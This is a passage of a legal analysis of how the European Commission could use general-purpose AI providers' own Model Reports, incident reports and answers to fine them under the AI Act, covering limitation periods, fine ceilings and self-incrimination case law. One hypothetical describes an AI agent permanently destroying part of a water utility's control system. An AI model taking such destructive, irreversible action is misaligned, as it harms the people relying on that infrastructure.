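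If the thieves got in through a security flaw that the company had not repaired by 2 August 2026, the failure to protect the model was a continuing breach, and the April report could still be useful evidence that the company had known about the flaw since March.

Most breaches that ended before August 2026 probably ended because the provider acted. Providers must keep their documentation up to date and manage systemic risks for as long as a model is on the market, so a gap from 2025 normally remained a breach until the provider closed it or withdrew the model. But when a report or notification is late, the breach ends once the document arrives. Signatories that found and fixed their mistakes in the first year therefore face little risk from having reported them.

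### Models from before August 2025

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. Under the Act, this delay applies to the providers' duties, while the Commission's enforcement powers have applied since August 2026. PPC Land instead described the delay as a later start for the enforcement powers over these models. The Commission may therefore be able to ask questions about an older model now, but it cannot find a breach of Article 53 or 55 until the deadline has passed.

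This transition period can cover recent releases, because later versions from the same training run count as the same model. The European Commission acknowledges that the transition may still apply to "a 'release' happening now". For example, a company might put the first version of a model on the market in June 2025 and release a much better version from the same training run in November 2026. If its Model Report on the new version shows that a test is missing, the company is not yet in breach. If it still has not run the test on 2 August 2027, the breach begins that day, and the Commission can use the 2026 report to prove it.

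A provider that relies on the transition will have to show that its new version comes from the old training run. The Commission notes that this may depend on technical details that are not public. The provider's training records could therefore help it avoid a fine, or show that the product was a new model and that the duties applied from the day of its release.

### How long does the Commission have?

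Under Article 10 of the Procedural Regulation, the Commission has five years from the conduct to fine a provider. If the conduct continued or the provider repeated it, the five years begin when it stopped. In the example of the missing biological test, they would run from 30 November 2026 to 30 November 2031.

Any action the Commission takes to investigate the conduct restarts the five years. The regulation lists requests for information, requests for access to a model, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings among these actions. If the Commission sent a request about the missing test on 1 June 2030, it would have until 1 June 2035. A further request in 2034 would give it more time, but only until 30 November 2036, because the total cannot exceed ten years. Time during which a Commission decision is before the Court of Justice does not count towards this limit.

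A provider does not restart the period by sending a Model Report, because only the Commission's own actions can do that. It is less clear whether technical compliance dialogues restart it. The list of actions that do so does not mention them, but the list is not exhaustive, so the answer would depend on whether officials held the dialogue "for the purpose of" an investigation. If the Commission argued that a dialogue had restarted the period, it would also be admitting that the dialogue was part of an investigation, which is hard to reconcile with its description of these dialogues as support for providers.

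The five-year limitation period runs even if the Commission does not know about the breach. A company can therefore escape a fine for a one-off breach, such as a late incident report, by hiding it until the period ends. Prompt disclosure gives the Commission almost the full five years to act. Hiding has a much smaller advantage for continuing breaches, because the period begins only when the company corrects them.

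## Which infringements could the documents prove, and how would a fine be set?

A Model Report or incident report is most useful to the Commission for proving that a provider breached a duty in Article 53 or 55, such as the duty to test its model properly or to report an incident without undue delay. A false statement is a separate ground for a fine, but probably only if the provider made it in response to a formal request. The AI Act caps the fine and requires the Commission to consider commitments under the Code when setting the amount, but it has no provision to reduce the fine for honesty.

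Article 101(1), in the European Union's consolidated text of July 2026, lists four grounds. The Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act
- failed to comply with a request under Article 91, "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information"
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92

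### Intent and negligence

The words "intentionally or negligently" come before the list, so they apply to all four grounds. The Act does not define either term. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about data protection fines, the Court of Justice held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it realised this. The authority does not have to show that management knew about the conduct. The Court would probably read Article 101 the same way.

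A company's own documents help the Commission most in proving what the company knew, which is usually hard to do. A company that names a missing test in its Model Report cannot later claim to have overlooked it. The report can also help the company, because a careful explanation of why it chose one test over another is evidence that it took care.

Legal advice is a poor defence. In *Schenker* (2013), the Court held that companies in a cartel could not escape a fine on the ground that a law firm had told them their arrangement was lawful. Relying on the Code is a better defence, because the Commission itself found the Code adequate. A company that did exactly what a specific measure describes could argue that it had no reason to think the law required more. That argument could defeat an allegation of negligence even if the company had fallen short of Article 55.

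### Infringing the Act's duties

The Act does not list the "relevant provisions", but they must include the duties of model providers. The Code is not one of these provisions, so the Commission has to connect each weakness in a document to a duty in the Act.

| Document | Infringement it could help prove | What the Commission would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Article 52 notification | Late notification | When the provider knew the model would reach the threshold |
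| Framework | Failure to assess or reduce systemic risks, Article 55(1)(b) | That the provider fell short of the Act and not only of its own plan |
| Model Report | Inadequate evaluation, Article 55(1)(a), or risk reduction, Article 55(1)(b) | What the state of the art required at the time |
| Serious incident report | Late reporting, Article 55(1)(c), or inadequate cybersecurity, Article 55(1)(d) | When the provider learned of its model's involvement, or that its protection was already inadequate before the incident |
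| Transparency documentation | Missing or outdated documentation, Article 53(1)(a) | That the gap existed while the duty applied |

The third row may cause the most argument. The text reproduced in *Article 55* requires evaluations that use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". A Model Report shows what one company did, but not what a good developer would have done in the same month. The best evidence of that may be competitors' Model Reports. The provider must also document its adversarial testing, so a company that ran a test but kept no record would not meet that requirement.

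A break-in does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. The Court of Justice reached this conclusion under data protection law in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), where hackers had stolen data from the Bulgarian tax authority. An incident report becomes much stronger evidence if it also mentions, for example, a known flaw that the company had left unfixed for months.

### Does the penalty for misleading information cover an unprompted Model Report?

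Suppose a company claims in its Model Report that two outside laboratories tested its model, when only one did. If nobody asked for the report, it is unclear whether the company has "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" within the meaning of Article 101(1)(b).

Read literally, Article 101(1)(b) covers misleading information that a provider volunteers, because the reference to Article 91 requests applies only to the first half of the sentence. Article 99(5), reproduced in *Chapter XII*, penalises misleading information given to national authorities only "in reply to a request". Article 101 is in the same chapter but omits that limit, and the omission may have been deliberate. The AI Office also relies heavily on what signatories send unprompted, which is a practical reason to prefer the literal reading.

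The rest of the Act better supports the narrower reading. The last three grounds in Article 101(1) match the Commission's three powers to request information, measures and access. Under Article 91(4), a formal request must state the fines for false answers, but a company that volunteers a report gets no such warning. The summary beside Article 101 in the European Union's online version of the Act describes the information ground as failing to properly provide "requested information or documents", although the summary has no legal force.

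The word "incomplete" creates another difficulty for the literal reading. A formal request specifies the information required, so officials can check whether anything is missing from the answer. Only the Code lists what a Model Report should contain, and the Code creates no legal duties. It also allows a company to send an interim report first, without the evaluation results.

EU law requires penalties to have a clear legal basis. Legislators have said so explicitly when they wanted to penalise false statements outside replies to requests. The EU Merger Regulation, for example, lists misleading notifications separately from misleading replies. The narrower reading of Article 101(1)(b), which covers only replies to requests, is therefore the better one, but no court has ruled on the point, and a company would be unwise to rely on it.

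Even on this reading, few companies that told serious lies would avoid a fine. A company that invents a test has probably breached the duty to run one. A company that leaves the main cause out of an incident report has probably failed to report "relevant information" under Article 55(1)(c). The gap matters for false statements that conceal no other breach, such as the claim about the second laboratory, if one laboratory was enough, or a false account of the company's plans for the next six months.

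### How a formal request changes the position

If the AI Office asks for the same facts under Article 91, a false answer is clearly a ground for a fine, even if the company tested its model properly.

| | Unprompted Model Report | Reply to a formal request |
|---|---|---|
| Can the Commission fine a false statement in itself? | Uncertain, probably not | Yes |
| Can it fine silence? | Only if the Act requires the information | Yes |
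| What determines whether the information is complete? | The Code, which is not binding | The request |
| Has the company received a warning about fines? | No | Yes |
| Who is responsible for a lawyer's mistake? | No specific rule | The company |

The last row comes from Article 91(5), which lets lawyers answer on a company's behalf but keeps the company "fully responsible" for what they supply. In August 2026, Wilson Sonsini advised providers to set up legal review and accuracy checks for these answers. A signatory should also compare each answer with its earlier Model Reports, because the AI Office will make the same comparison.

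If officials request only a copy of the Model Report, a company that sends a true copy has arguably answered correctly, even if the report contains a falsehood. They would do better to ask directly which laboratory tested the model, on which dates and with what access. This gives the company a last chance to correct its report before the penalty for misleading information clearly applies, leaving aside how far it may refuse to incriminate itself.

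A statement in a technical compliance dialogue is not an answer to a formal request either. On the literal reading, a careless remark in such a meeting could bring as large a fine as a false written reply, which would give companies good reason to say very little.

### Ignoring a required measure

The Commission can fine a company just for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93. If the Commission asked a company to withdraw a model, and four months later the company sent a Model Report update that described the model as still on sale, the update would prove most of the case.

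The company's best defence would be that the Commission had no right to request the measure, for example because the measure was not "necessary and appropriate", as Article 93 requires (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*).

It is less clear whether the Commission can use this ground against a company that breaks commitments the Commission has made binding. The company offered those commitments, so they are not obviously measures the Commission "requested". The Digital Services Act makes breaking a binding commitment a separate ground for a fine, but Article 101 of the AI Act does not. The Commission could reopen the case and fine the company for the original infringement, but it would have to prove that infringement.

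Interim measures raise a similar problem, because Article 101 does not mention companies that disobey an urgent order under the Procedural Regulation. The Commission could avoid this by also requesting the same step under Article 93, where that article allows it.

### Refusing access for an evaluation

A provider can fail to provide access without openly refusing it. Under the Procedural Regulation, the European Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, and the provider must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. A connection so slow that officials could run only a tenth of their tests might therefore count as a failure to provide access.

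A Model Report could show that a company's excuse to the AI Office was false. Signatories must describe in the report the access they gave to internal and external evaluators, which may include a version of the model with few or no safeguards. A company that had described such a version could not credibly claim that none existed.

The European Commission's text of Article 92 requires a request for access to state its legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and the possible fines. A company could argue in its defence that one of these was missing, or show that the access went beyond what the evaluation needed. For example, officials who only want to know whether a model answers questions about explosives may not need its source code.

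### Three hypothetical cases

#### A report that records a skipped evaluation

A signatory releases a model on 9 November 2026. In its Model Report, it explains that it did not test whether the model can manipulate people on a large scale, because a study with human participants would have delayed the release by six weeks. It completes the study on 18 January 2027.

The fine would be based on an infringement of Article 55(1)(a), and perhaps of Article 55(1)(b) if the company had no other basis for assessing the risk. The report proves the omission and the reason for it, and shows that it was deliberate. The Commission could request the company's internal records to find out who made the decision and whether anyone objected.

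The company's best defence is that it already had enough evidence. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) does not require signatories to repeat earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". It also allows less advanced methods where these can "conclusively" rule out a risk. If the company had tested the previous version in June and the new one was no more persuasive on standard benchmarks, the defence could succeed. But the company gave a different reason in its report, saving six weeks, which is not a valid reason under the Act or the Code.

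The case would be much weaker if the company had run its own study and skipped only the external one. The company would probably have broken the Code, unless one of the Code's exceptions applied. But Article 55 does not mention external evaluators, so the Commission would have to show that the internal study was inadequate.

#### An incident report filed late

On 12 October 2026, a water utility emails a signatory to say that an AI agent has permanently destroyed part of its control system. The utility uses agents built on three companies' models, and it blames the signatory's model. On 27 October it sends logs that confirm this. The signatory reports the incident to the AI Office on 30 October.

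The ground for a fine would be an infringement of Article 55(1)(c), which requires incident reports "without undue delay". If the company suspected its model's involvement "with reasonable likelihood" on 12 October, the Code's two-day deadline for critical infrastructure expired on 14 October and the report was 16 days late. The incident report may not show when the company first heard from the utility, so the Commission would want the email.

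The company could argue that an unsupported accusation did not amount to reasonable suspicion when two other models were in use. If the deadline is counted from 27 October, the report was due on the 29th and arrived one day late, which would hardly be "undue". This is a good defence if the company investigated at once. But if the email went unread for two weeks, the Commission could call that negligent, since signatories agree to set up ways of tracking such information before an incident happens.

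The company could not easily argue that it was waiting for the full facts, because Samwald and colleagues allow approximate dates and acknowledged gaps in the first report.

#### A false statement, made twice

On 16 November 2026, a signatory states in its Model Report that outside evaluators had 20 business days to test its model. On 1 February 2027, the AI Office asks under Article 91 how long the evaluators had, and the signatory repeats the figure, but the evaluators' records show eight days.

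The February answer falls under the second ground because it is an incorrect reply to a formal request. The November statement falls under it only if Article 101(1)(b) is read literally. If eight days were too few for a proper evaluation, the Commission could also allege an infringement of Article 55. It might already have the evidence, because signatories must submit any available reports from their external evaluators and may have the evaluators send details of their access directly to the AI Office.

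The company's best defence is that the figure was true. The 20 days suggested in the Code cover designing, debugging and analysing an evaluation as well as running it. If the evaluators spent eight days running tests and twelve preparing and analysing them, the company's answer was correct, or at worst unclear. If the figure was wrong, the company could argue that it made an honest mistake, which would rule out intent but not negligence, since it could have found the error by phoning the evaluators.

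The Commission has dealt with a similar pair of statements under merger law. In 2017, it fined Facebook €110 million for saying it could not reliably match its users' accounts with those of WhatsApp, which Facebook was buying. Half of the fine was for making the statement in the merger notification, and half was for repeating it in reply to a request. Under the AI Act, only the fine for the reply would have a secure legal basis.

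### The ceiling

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum only for providers with a turnover above €500 million.

| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Ceiling | Ceiling as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 million | €1.2 million | €15 million | 37.5% |
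| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | 3% |

The rule is harsh on small companies because Article 101, unlike Article 99, does not limit fines for small and medium-sized companies to the lower of the two amounts. Under Article 99, which covers fines by national authorities, the maximum for the company in the first row would be €1.2 million. The Commission must still keep its fines proportionate, so the company is unlikely to pay anything near €15 million.

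The maximum fine is the same for all four grounds. The company in the last row could in theory pay €1.2 billion for a misleading answer, as much as for releasing an untested model. If it had misled a national authority instead, Article 99(5) would limit the fine to 1% of turnover, or €400 million.

A fast-growing developer's maximum fine depends on which year counts as the "preceding" one. Under similar wording in competition law, the Court of Justice normally uses the last full year before the decision. If a company had a turnover of €4 billion when it broke the law and €20 billion in the year before the decision, its maximum fine would be €600 million rather than €120 million.

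It is also uncertain whose turnover counts when a developer belongs to a larger group. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, the Court based the ceiling for data protection fines on the turnover of the whole economic unit, because data protection law refers to an "undertaking". Article 101 refers only to the provider. A subsidiary could therefore argue that its parent's turnover is irrelevant. The Commission would answer that large groups could then lower their maximum fine by putting their models in a small company.

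### How the Commission sets the amount

Under Article 101, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Neither the Act nor the Procedural Regulation contains a formula, so a model provider can calculate only the maximum fine. In competition law, companies can at least estimate a fine, because the Commission's published guidelines start from a share of the sales affected and multiply it by the number of years the infringement lasted.

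On these criteria, the late incident report would probably attract the smallest fine of the three examples, since the delay was short and had ended. The failure to evaluate was deliberate and lasted ten weeks, but its gravity would depend partly on what the study found in January. The false answer stood only briefly, but it could have misled officials about whether the model was safe, so the Commission might consider it the most serious.

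Article 101 also mentions a "periodic penalty payment", a sum that builds up until a company complies, and the Procedural Regulation sets time limits for such payments. But the Commission probably cannot impose them, because Article 101 does not empower it to do so or set a rate.

A company that challenges its fine takes a risk. The Court of Justice can cancel or reduce it, but can also increase it.

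### What Code commitments are worth

The Act and the Guidelines differ on how Code commitments affect a fine. Under Article 101(1) of the Act, the Commission "shall" take into account commitments "made" in codes of practice. Under paragraph 96 of the Guidelines, it "may" treat commitments as a mitigating factor if the provider has "implemented" them.

The two verbs are compatible, because the Commission can consider the commitments and still decide not to lower the fine. If it ignored the commitments, its decision would be open to challenge, but probably not if it explained why they made no difference.

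The difference between "made" and "implemented" is harder to resolve. A signatory that promised to test for a risk and then did not gets no benefit under the Guidelines, but the Act still requires the Commission to consider the promise. The Act does not require the promise to count in the company's favour. The Commission could argue that breaking it makes the infringement worse, because the company knew what it should have done. But a company that had signed the voluntary Code would then pay more than one that had not, for the same conduct. It would be fairer to give the broken promise no weight and to judge what the company knew from the other evidence.

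The signatories that most need a reduced fine may also be the least likely to get one. A company that carried out the commitment relevant to its case has usually complied with the Act on that point, so there is nothing to fine. The reduction therefore matters mainly for companies that did most, but not all, of what they promised. A company that skipped one of four required risk evaluations could cite the other three in mitigation, but an excellent copyright policy should count for little.

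### Does candour count?

When national authorities set fines, Article 99(7) requires them to consider, as appropriate, how far a company cooperated and whether it reported the infringement itself. Article 101, which governs fines by the Commission, does not mention either factor. A company that reports its own infringement could therefore get credit for it from a national authority, but has no assurance under the Act of credit from the Commission.

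The Commission can still give credit for cooperation. The Merger Regulation also lists only the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement, yet the Commission took Facebook's cooperation into account when it set the fine in 2017. The AI Act leaves more room to do so, because it also refers to proportionality and appropriateness. The Code commits signatories to sending the AI Office an unredacted Model Report, so a signatory that reported its own failure there can also argue that it implemented a commitment, which the Commission must consider. A non-signatory that was just as open could rely only on the Commission's discretion.

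Disclosing a gap early may also reduce a fine by shortening the infringement. In the first example, the signatory disclosed the missing study and completed it ten weeks after release. If it had said nothing and an employee had revealed the gap two years later, the infringement would have lasted ten times as long, and the Commission would have had good reason to treat it as more serious.

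## Which rights limit the use of a provider's own statements?

A provider may refuse to admit an infringement when the Commission compels it to answer, but this right does not cover a Model Report that the provider chose to send. The EU courts also stop authorities from using information outside the procedure in which they obtained it. This rule would not help the provider much either, because the purposes for which the AI Office receives such reports probably include fining companies under the AI Act. The provider's remaining rights are to see the evidence, answer the accusation and go to court.

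Most of the case law on these rights comes from competition law, under which the Commission has fined companies for more than fifty years. No court has yet applied it to the AI Act, but it should apply there too, because the courts based these rights largely on general principles of EU law that bind the Commission in every field.

### The right not to admit an infringement

In *Orkem* (1989), the Commission demanded information from a chemicals company it suspected of fixing prices. The Court of Justice held that the company had no general right to silence, but that the Commission could not compel it to give "answers which might involve an admission on its part". According to the case summary *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)*, the Commission went too far when it asked for details of "every step or concerted measure" that the company might have considered or taken to support price initiatives.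 The Court gave the same reasons on the same day in *Case 27/88* (1989), brought by the chemicals group Solvay.

*Mannesmannröhren-Werke AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2001), a judgment of the Court of First Instance (now the General Court), clarified which questions a company must answer. The Commission had asked a steel tube maker about its meetings with European and Japanese competitors, and threatened a penalty of 1,000 ecus (the forerunner of the euro) for each day without an answer. The company had to supply the dates, places and participants, and hand over minutes and travel records. It did not have to describe the purpose of the meetings or the decisions taken there, because the Commission already suspected that the purpose was to fix prices. The court also struck out a question about how the meetings related to four older agreements, because answering it would have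 required the company to assess the nature of the decisions taken at the meetings.

Existing documents have no such protection. In *Commission of the European Communities v SGL Carbon AG* (2006), the Court of Justice held that a company must produce documents even if they are evidence against it. The lower court had decided that a cartel member could refuse to hand over working documents and handwritten notes from cartel meetings. The Court of Justice also increased SGL's fine, as the European Commission (2006) noted with approval.

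Lawyers still describe the right as narrow, for example in Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025). Companies have long argued that it should be wider, citing the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in *Funke v. France* (1993) that France could not punish a man for refusing to hand over his own bank statements. *The Privilege against Self-Incrimination in EU Competition Law* (2023) asks whether the EU case law needs updating. When a company made this argument in 2001, EU judges set aside the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights because it was newer than the decision they were reviewing. That reason no longer applies to new decisions, because the Charter has been binding since 2009.

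Even so, a wider right to silence looks unlikely for companies, which make up nearly all model providers. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the Court of Justice recognised a fuller right for a man accused of insider dealing, but distinguished his position from that of companies in competition cases.

### Reports and answers under the AI Act

| Statement | Does the law compel it? | What the provider may withhold |
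|---|---|---|
| Model Report sent under the Code | No | Anything, but it would then be breaking its commitments |
| Serious incident report | Yes, for the relevant information | Probably a statement that it broke the law |
| Existing document requested under Article 91 | Yes | Nothing on grounds of self-incrimination |
| New answer to a request under Article 91 | Yes | An answer that would admit an infringement |

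#### A report sent unprompted

The right in *Orkem* protects a company from being compelled to admit a breach. A signatory writes its Model Report because it joined a voluntary code, which it can leave at any time, so the Commission may rely even on an open admission of a breach in that report.

The prospect of fewer formal requests and a lower fine gives a signatory an incentive to speak but does not compel it, so an argument that it spoke under pressure would probably fail. Cartel members often confess in return for a lower fine, and in *Finnboard* (2000) the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission may reward a company that helps it voluntarily.

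#### A report the Act requires

Serious incident reports are mandatory under Article 55, but the Act requires only "relevant information" about the incident and possible corrective measures. Under the *Orkem* test, a company would have to report that a filter was off from 3 to 9 September, but it probably wouldn't have to say that its safeguards were inadequate.

The Code goes further and asks for a root cause analysis. A signatory provides this voluntarily, so it would struggle to claim later that the law had forced it to.

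In *O'Halloran and Francis v. the United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights allowed the UK to punish car owners who refused to say who had been driving when a speed camera caught their car, partly because people who keep cars accept the rules that come with them. The same reasoning fits a provider that objects to the reporting duty itself, because it chose to sell a model with systemic risk.

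Legislators can offer more protection. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, for instance, bars authorities from using a company's notification of a data breach to fine it, unless the company agrees. The AI Act contains no equivalent for incident reports.

#### An answer to a formal request

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a provider released a model without testing whether it helps with cyberattacks. It could put these questions under Article 91:

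- On which dates did you test the model, and which version did you use?
- Please send the minutes of the meeting that approved the release.
- Why did you release a model that you had not adequately evaluated?

The provider has to answer the first question and send the minutes. It may refuse to answer the third question, because any direct answer would accept that the evaluation was inadequate.

A fourth question, "Did you test the final version?", is harder. In a cartel case, proof that a meeting took place establishes little until the Commission shows what the meeting was for. Under Article 55, failing to run a test may be almost the whole infringement, so a provider that truthfully answers "no" is stating a fact but also coming close to admitting the infringement. The Commission still has the better argument that the provider must answer, because the Court of First Instance held that companies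 must answer purely factual questions, and the provider can still argue that the Act did not require the test or that earlier results were enough.

The right to refuse also does not cover what a company has already written down. If an internal memo describes the testing as inadequate, the AI Office can demand the memo, even though it could not require the company to say the same thing in an answer. This rule exposes signatories more than other providers, because the Code commits them to recording their reasons and decisions.

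A provider that declines to answer a question should say so openly. SGL Carbon gave an incomplete and misleading answer to a question it was entitled to refuse, and the Court of Justice held that such an answer did not show the spirit of cooperation needed for a reduced fine.

#### An admission in a civil case

Providers also have to answer questions in private lawsuits, for example when an author sues over copyright. In *Otto BV v Postbank NV* (1993), the Court of Justice held that EU law does not entitle a company to refuse to make an admission in a civil case that cannot lead to a public penalty. However, the Commission may not use an admission obtained this way to prove an infringement of the competition rules or to justify an investigation. If this principle extends to the AI Act, an admission that a national court compels would be better protected than one the provider volunteered in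 its Model Report.

### What is a "simple request"?

Mätzler reported that the AI Office's first formal requests, of 24 August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information". In competition law, a simple request is one that a company may ignore without being fined, although the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. If the company does not reply, the Commission can require an answer by binding decision, which the company can challenge in court.

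The AI Act has no such second stage. Under Article 91, a provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply, so answering is not optional, despite the title.

A provider that stayed silent would still have some defence. The warning about fines that Article 91 requires covers false or incomplete answers, but not silence. The European Commission's Procedural Regulation also specifies that the Commission requests access to a model by "decision", but does not specify this for information. A company that knew the term from competition law could say it honestly believed it could choose whether to answer. This would count against a finding of intent, though perhaps not of negligence, since its lawyers could have read Article 101.

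Whether a request is labelled "simple" also matters for self-incrimination. In a case brought by the steel company Dalmine, whose judgment Lexploria reproduces, the Court of First Instance linked the right to silence to requests made by binding decision. A company that can ignore a request without penalty does not need a right to refuse it. If the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a "simple" request under the AI Act, the provider is compelled to answer and should have the right described in *Orkem*. The Commission cannot reasonably deny the provider that right on the ground that the request is voluntary.

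### Using information for another purpose

In October 1983, Commission officials inspected several companies over a suspected cartel in polypropylene, a plastic. Their findings led the Commission to suspect cartels in two other plastics, and in 1987 it inspected Dow's Dutch subsidiary. Dow objected that the Commission had used the earlier findings for a new purpose. The Court of Justice held in *Dow Benelux NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1989) that the Commission could not rely on such findings as evidence on an unrelated subject, but could open a new inquiry to verify them.

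*Dirección General de Defensa de la Competencia v Asociación Española* (1992) gives providers more support. A group of Spanish banks had sent the Commission details of their agreements, partly in reply to requests and partly in a voluntary notification. Spain's competition authority then brought a case against the banks, which complained that the case was based on those documents. The competition rules of the time limited the use of replies to requests but did not mention voluntary notifications. The Court of Justice protected both, holding that even without an express rule, the use of information must stay "within the legal scope of the procedure" in which the authority obtained it.

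A signatory could therefore argue that the AI Act's silence does not let the Commission do as it likes with a Model Report. It could add that the Court wanted to preserve a bargain in which companies that notified an agreement received immunity from fines for their later conduct under it. Signatories also disclosed information in the hope of better treatment.

The same judgment gives grounds to reject this argument, because the banks faced a different authority acting in a separate procedure. The Court of Justice noted that the Commission could still fine a notifying company for its conduct before the notification. The immunity was also written into the regulation, whereas nobody promised signatories immunity. Since one objective of the Code is to let the AI Office assess compliance, a fine for breaching Article 55 probably falls within the scope of the procedure.

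The limit would matter more in a case under another law. Suppose a provider mentions in its Model Report that it agreed with a rival to delay a release. The Commission's competition officials could not use the report as evidence of a cartel, at least without an express rule allowing it, but they could investigate because of it. They could then ask for the provider's emails with the rival, and under *SGL Carbon* the provider would have to hand them over.

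### Would an explicit use clause help?

In EU competition law, Article 28 of Regulation 1/2003 provides that information the Commission collects with its investigative powers "shall be used only for the purpose for which it was acquired", with exceptions for cooperation with national authorities and courts. Neither the AI Act nor the Procedural Regulation contains such a clause for the Commission's cases against model providers.

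| Provision | What it limits | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 1/2003, Article 28 | Use for a purpose other than the original one | The Commission and national competition authorities |
| AI Act, Article 78 | Disclosure, and storage after the purpose has ended | The Commission and others who apply the Act |
| Procedural Regulation, Article 8(10) | Use outside the case or related cases under the AI Act | Those who obtain documents through access to the file |

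Even if legislators copied the missing clause from Article 28 into the AI Act, the Commission could still use a provider's answer about its testing to prove that the testing was inadequate. Article 28 does not stop the Commission from fining companies on the basis of their own answers, and the Commission regularly does so in competition cases.

Article 8(10) does not bind the Commission. The closest equivalent is in the case law and Article 339 of the EU Treaty, which imposes professional secrecy on the Commission's officials. In the Spanish banks case, the judges interpreted an earlier version of that article as preventing authorities from using confidential information for a purpose other than the original one. These rules should keep a Model Report from being used as evidence in unrelated cases, but the Commission can still use it under the AI Act.

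A provider has a somewhat stronger position when it answers a formal request, because Article 91 obliges the Commission to state the purpose of the request. If the AI Office asked about cybersecurity and the answer revealed a gap in the provider's copyright policy, the provider could cite *Dow Benelux* and object to the use of that answer in a copyright case. But the AI Office could send a second request about copyright, or avoid the problem by stating a broad purpose in the first request, such as checking compliance with all of Articles 53 and 55.

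In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission cannot justify a request for information with reasons that are too brief, vague and generic, as the National Law Review explained. The Court annulled the decision behind a long questionnaire sent to a cement company.

### The right to respond

A provider has at least 21 days to respond in writing to the preliminary findings, and this response is its main chance to put its own statements in context. The Court of First Instance has said that a company may show that its answers and documents "have a different meaning from that ascribed to them by the Commission". For example, a provider might explain that "not tested" in its Model Report meant that no outside laboratory had tested the model, and attach the results of its own tests.

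The Procedural Regulation provides only for a written response. In competition cases, a company can also ask for an oral hearing, run by a hearing officer from outside the investigating team. A model provider has no such right, although much of its defence may depend on technical points that engineers could explain better in person.

The provider also has rights before the Commission orders measures, such as new safeguards or the withdrawal of a model. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the provision that extends Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation to model providers. Article 18 requires an authority to give its exact grounds and normally allow the company at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible.

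### Access to the file

The provider already has its own Model Report. What it needs to see is the other evidence, such as customers' complaints or competitors' reports.

Under Article 8 of the Procedural Regulation, the European Commission grants access to its file in two forms. The provider receives every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets removed. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the whole file without redactions, except for documents the Commission withholds in exceptional circumstances. They may not pass on what they read, and must report if they take a job with the provider or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation.

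This arrangement protects competitors but makes the defence harder. Suppose the Commission relies on a rival's test logs. The provider's outside expert can read them in full but cannot discuss them with the engineers who built the model. The expert has one week to ask for a version that the engineers may see, and the Commission grants the request only if such a version is indispensable to the defence. The Commission may also give the outside advisers redacted documents instead of unrestricted access, to avoid disproportionate delay or work.

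In *Imperial Chemical Industries plc v Commission of the European Communities* (1995), the Court of First Instance annulled a decision against the chemicals company ICI because the Commission had withheld documents that might have helped the company's defence.

#### What the provider may not see

Article 8(5) excludes internal documents from access. These may include officials' notes of a technical compliance dialogue, so a provider might never see how the officials recorded its remarks. In *Intel* (2017), the Court of Justice held that the Commission must record interviews it conducts to gather information for a competition case, but the Court based this duty on specific competition rules that have no equivalent in the AI Act. Providers would be wise to keep their own minutes and send the AI Office a copy.

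The same paragraph lets the Commission bring an otherwise excluded document into the case when it needs the document to prove an infringement, but this does not override the right against self-incrimination. The Commission adopted the Procedural Regulation under powers in the AI Act, so it could not use that regulation to remove a fundamental right.

#### Protecting business secrets

A provider must also protect its secrets, because other people may see the decision and parts of the file. The Commission can set a deadline for the provider to identify confidential information, and may treat information as non-confidential if the provider misses it. If the Commission disagrees with a claim of secrecy, it must tell the provider that it intends to disclose the information and allow one week for objections. It can still decide to disclose the information after an objection, but it must give reasons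 and wait at least another week. The provider could use that time to ask a court to stop the disclosure.

### What the industry objected to

CCIA Europe's *Consultation Response* (2026) sets out the technology trade association's objections to the draft Procedural Regulation. It dates from April 2026, three months before the Commission adopted the final version.

| What CCIA Europe wanted | Final text |
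|---|---|
| At least four weeks to respond to preliminary findings, and up to two months in complex cases, instead of 14 days | At least 21 days, and the provider may request an extension |
| Exceptions to the 50-page limit on responses | No exceptions, but annexes that serve only as evidence do not count |
| Extensions of the one-week period for objecting to disclosure | One week, with no specific provision for extending it |
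| Access to the file only for those who need to know | Unredacted documents only for named outside advisers |
| A right to object to outside experts who evaluate a model | The provider may submit reasoned concerns, and the Commission may dismiss an expert |
| No power to make providers switch off logging | The power remains, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require |
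| No interim measures, or at least a right to be heard first | Interim measures remain, and the regulation does not mention a hearing |

The extra week for responding is the clearest gain, but providers still have less time than companies in competition cases, which have at least four weeks. The Commission also made a smaller concession on live data from a provider's systems. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to consult the provider on how to transmit such data, and under the final text the Commission "may invite the provider to propose other methods".

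The association asked for the procedural rights in Article 18 of the market surveillance regulation to apply to interim measures. Providers arguably have these rights already, because Article 94 of the AI Act applies Article 18 to them. The Commission could rely on Article 18's exception for urgent cases, but would have to hear the provider soon afterwards.

CCIA Europe was concerned about who besides the Commission might see a company's secrets. It did not ask for a use restriction or a rule on self-incrimination. The companies it represents may have accepted that the Commission would use their documents against them, or they may have thought a restriction was politically unachievable.

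### Review by the courts

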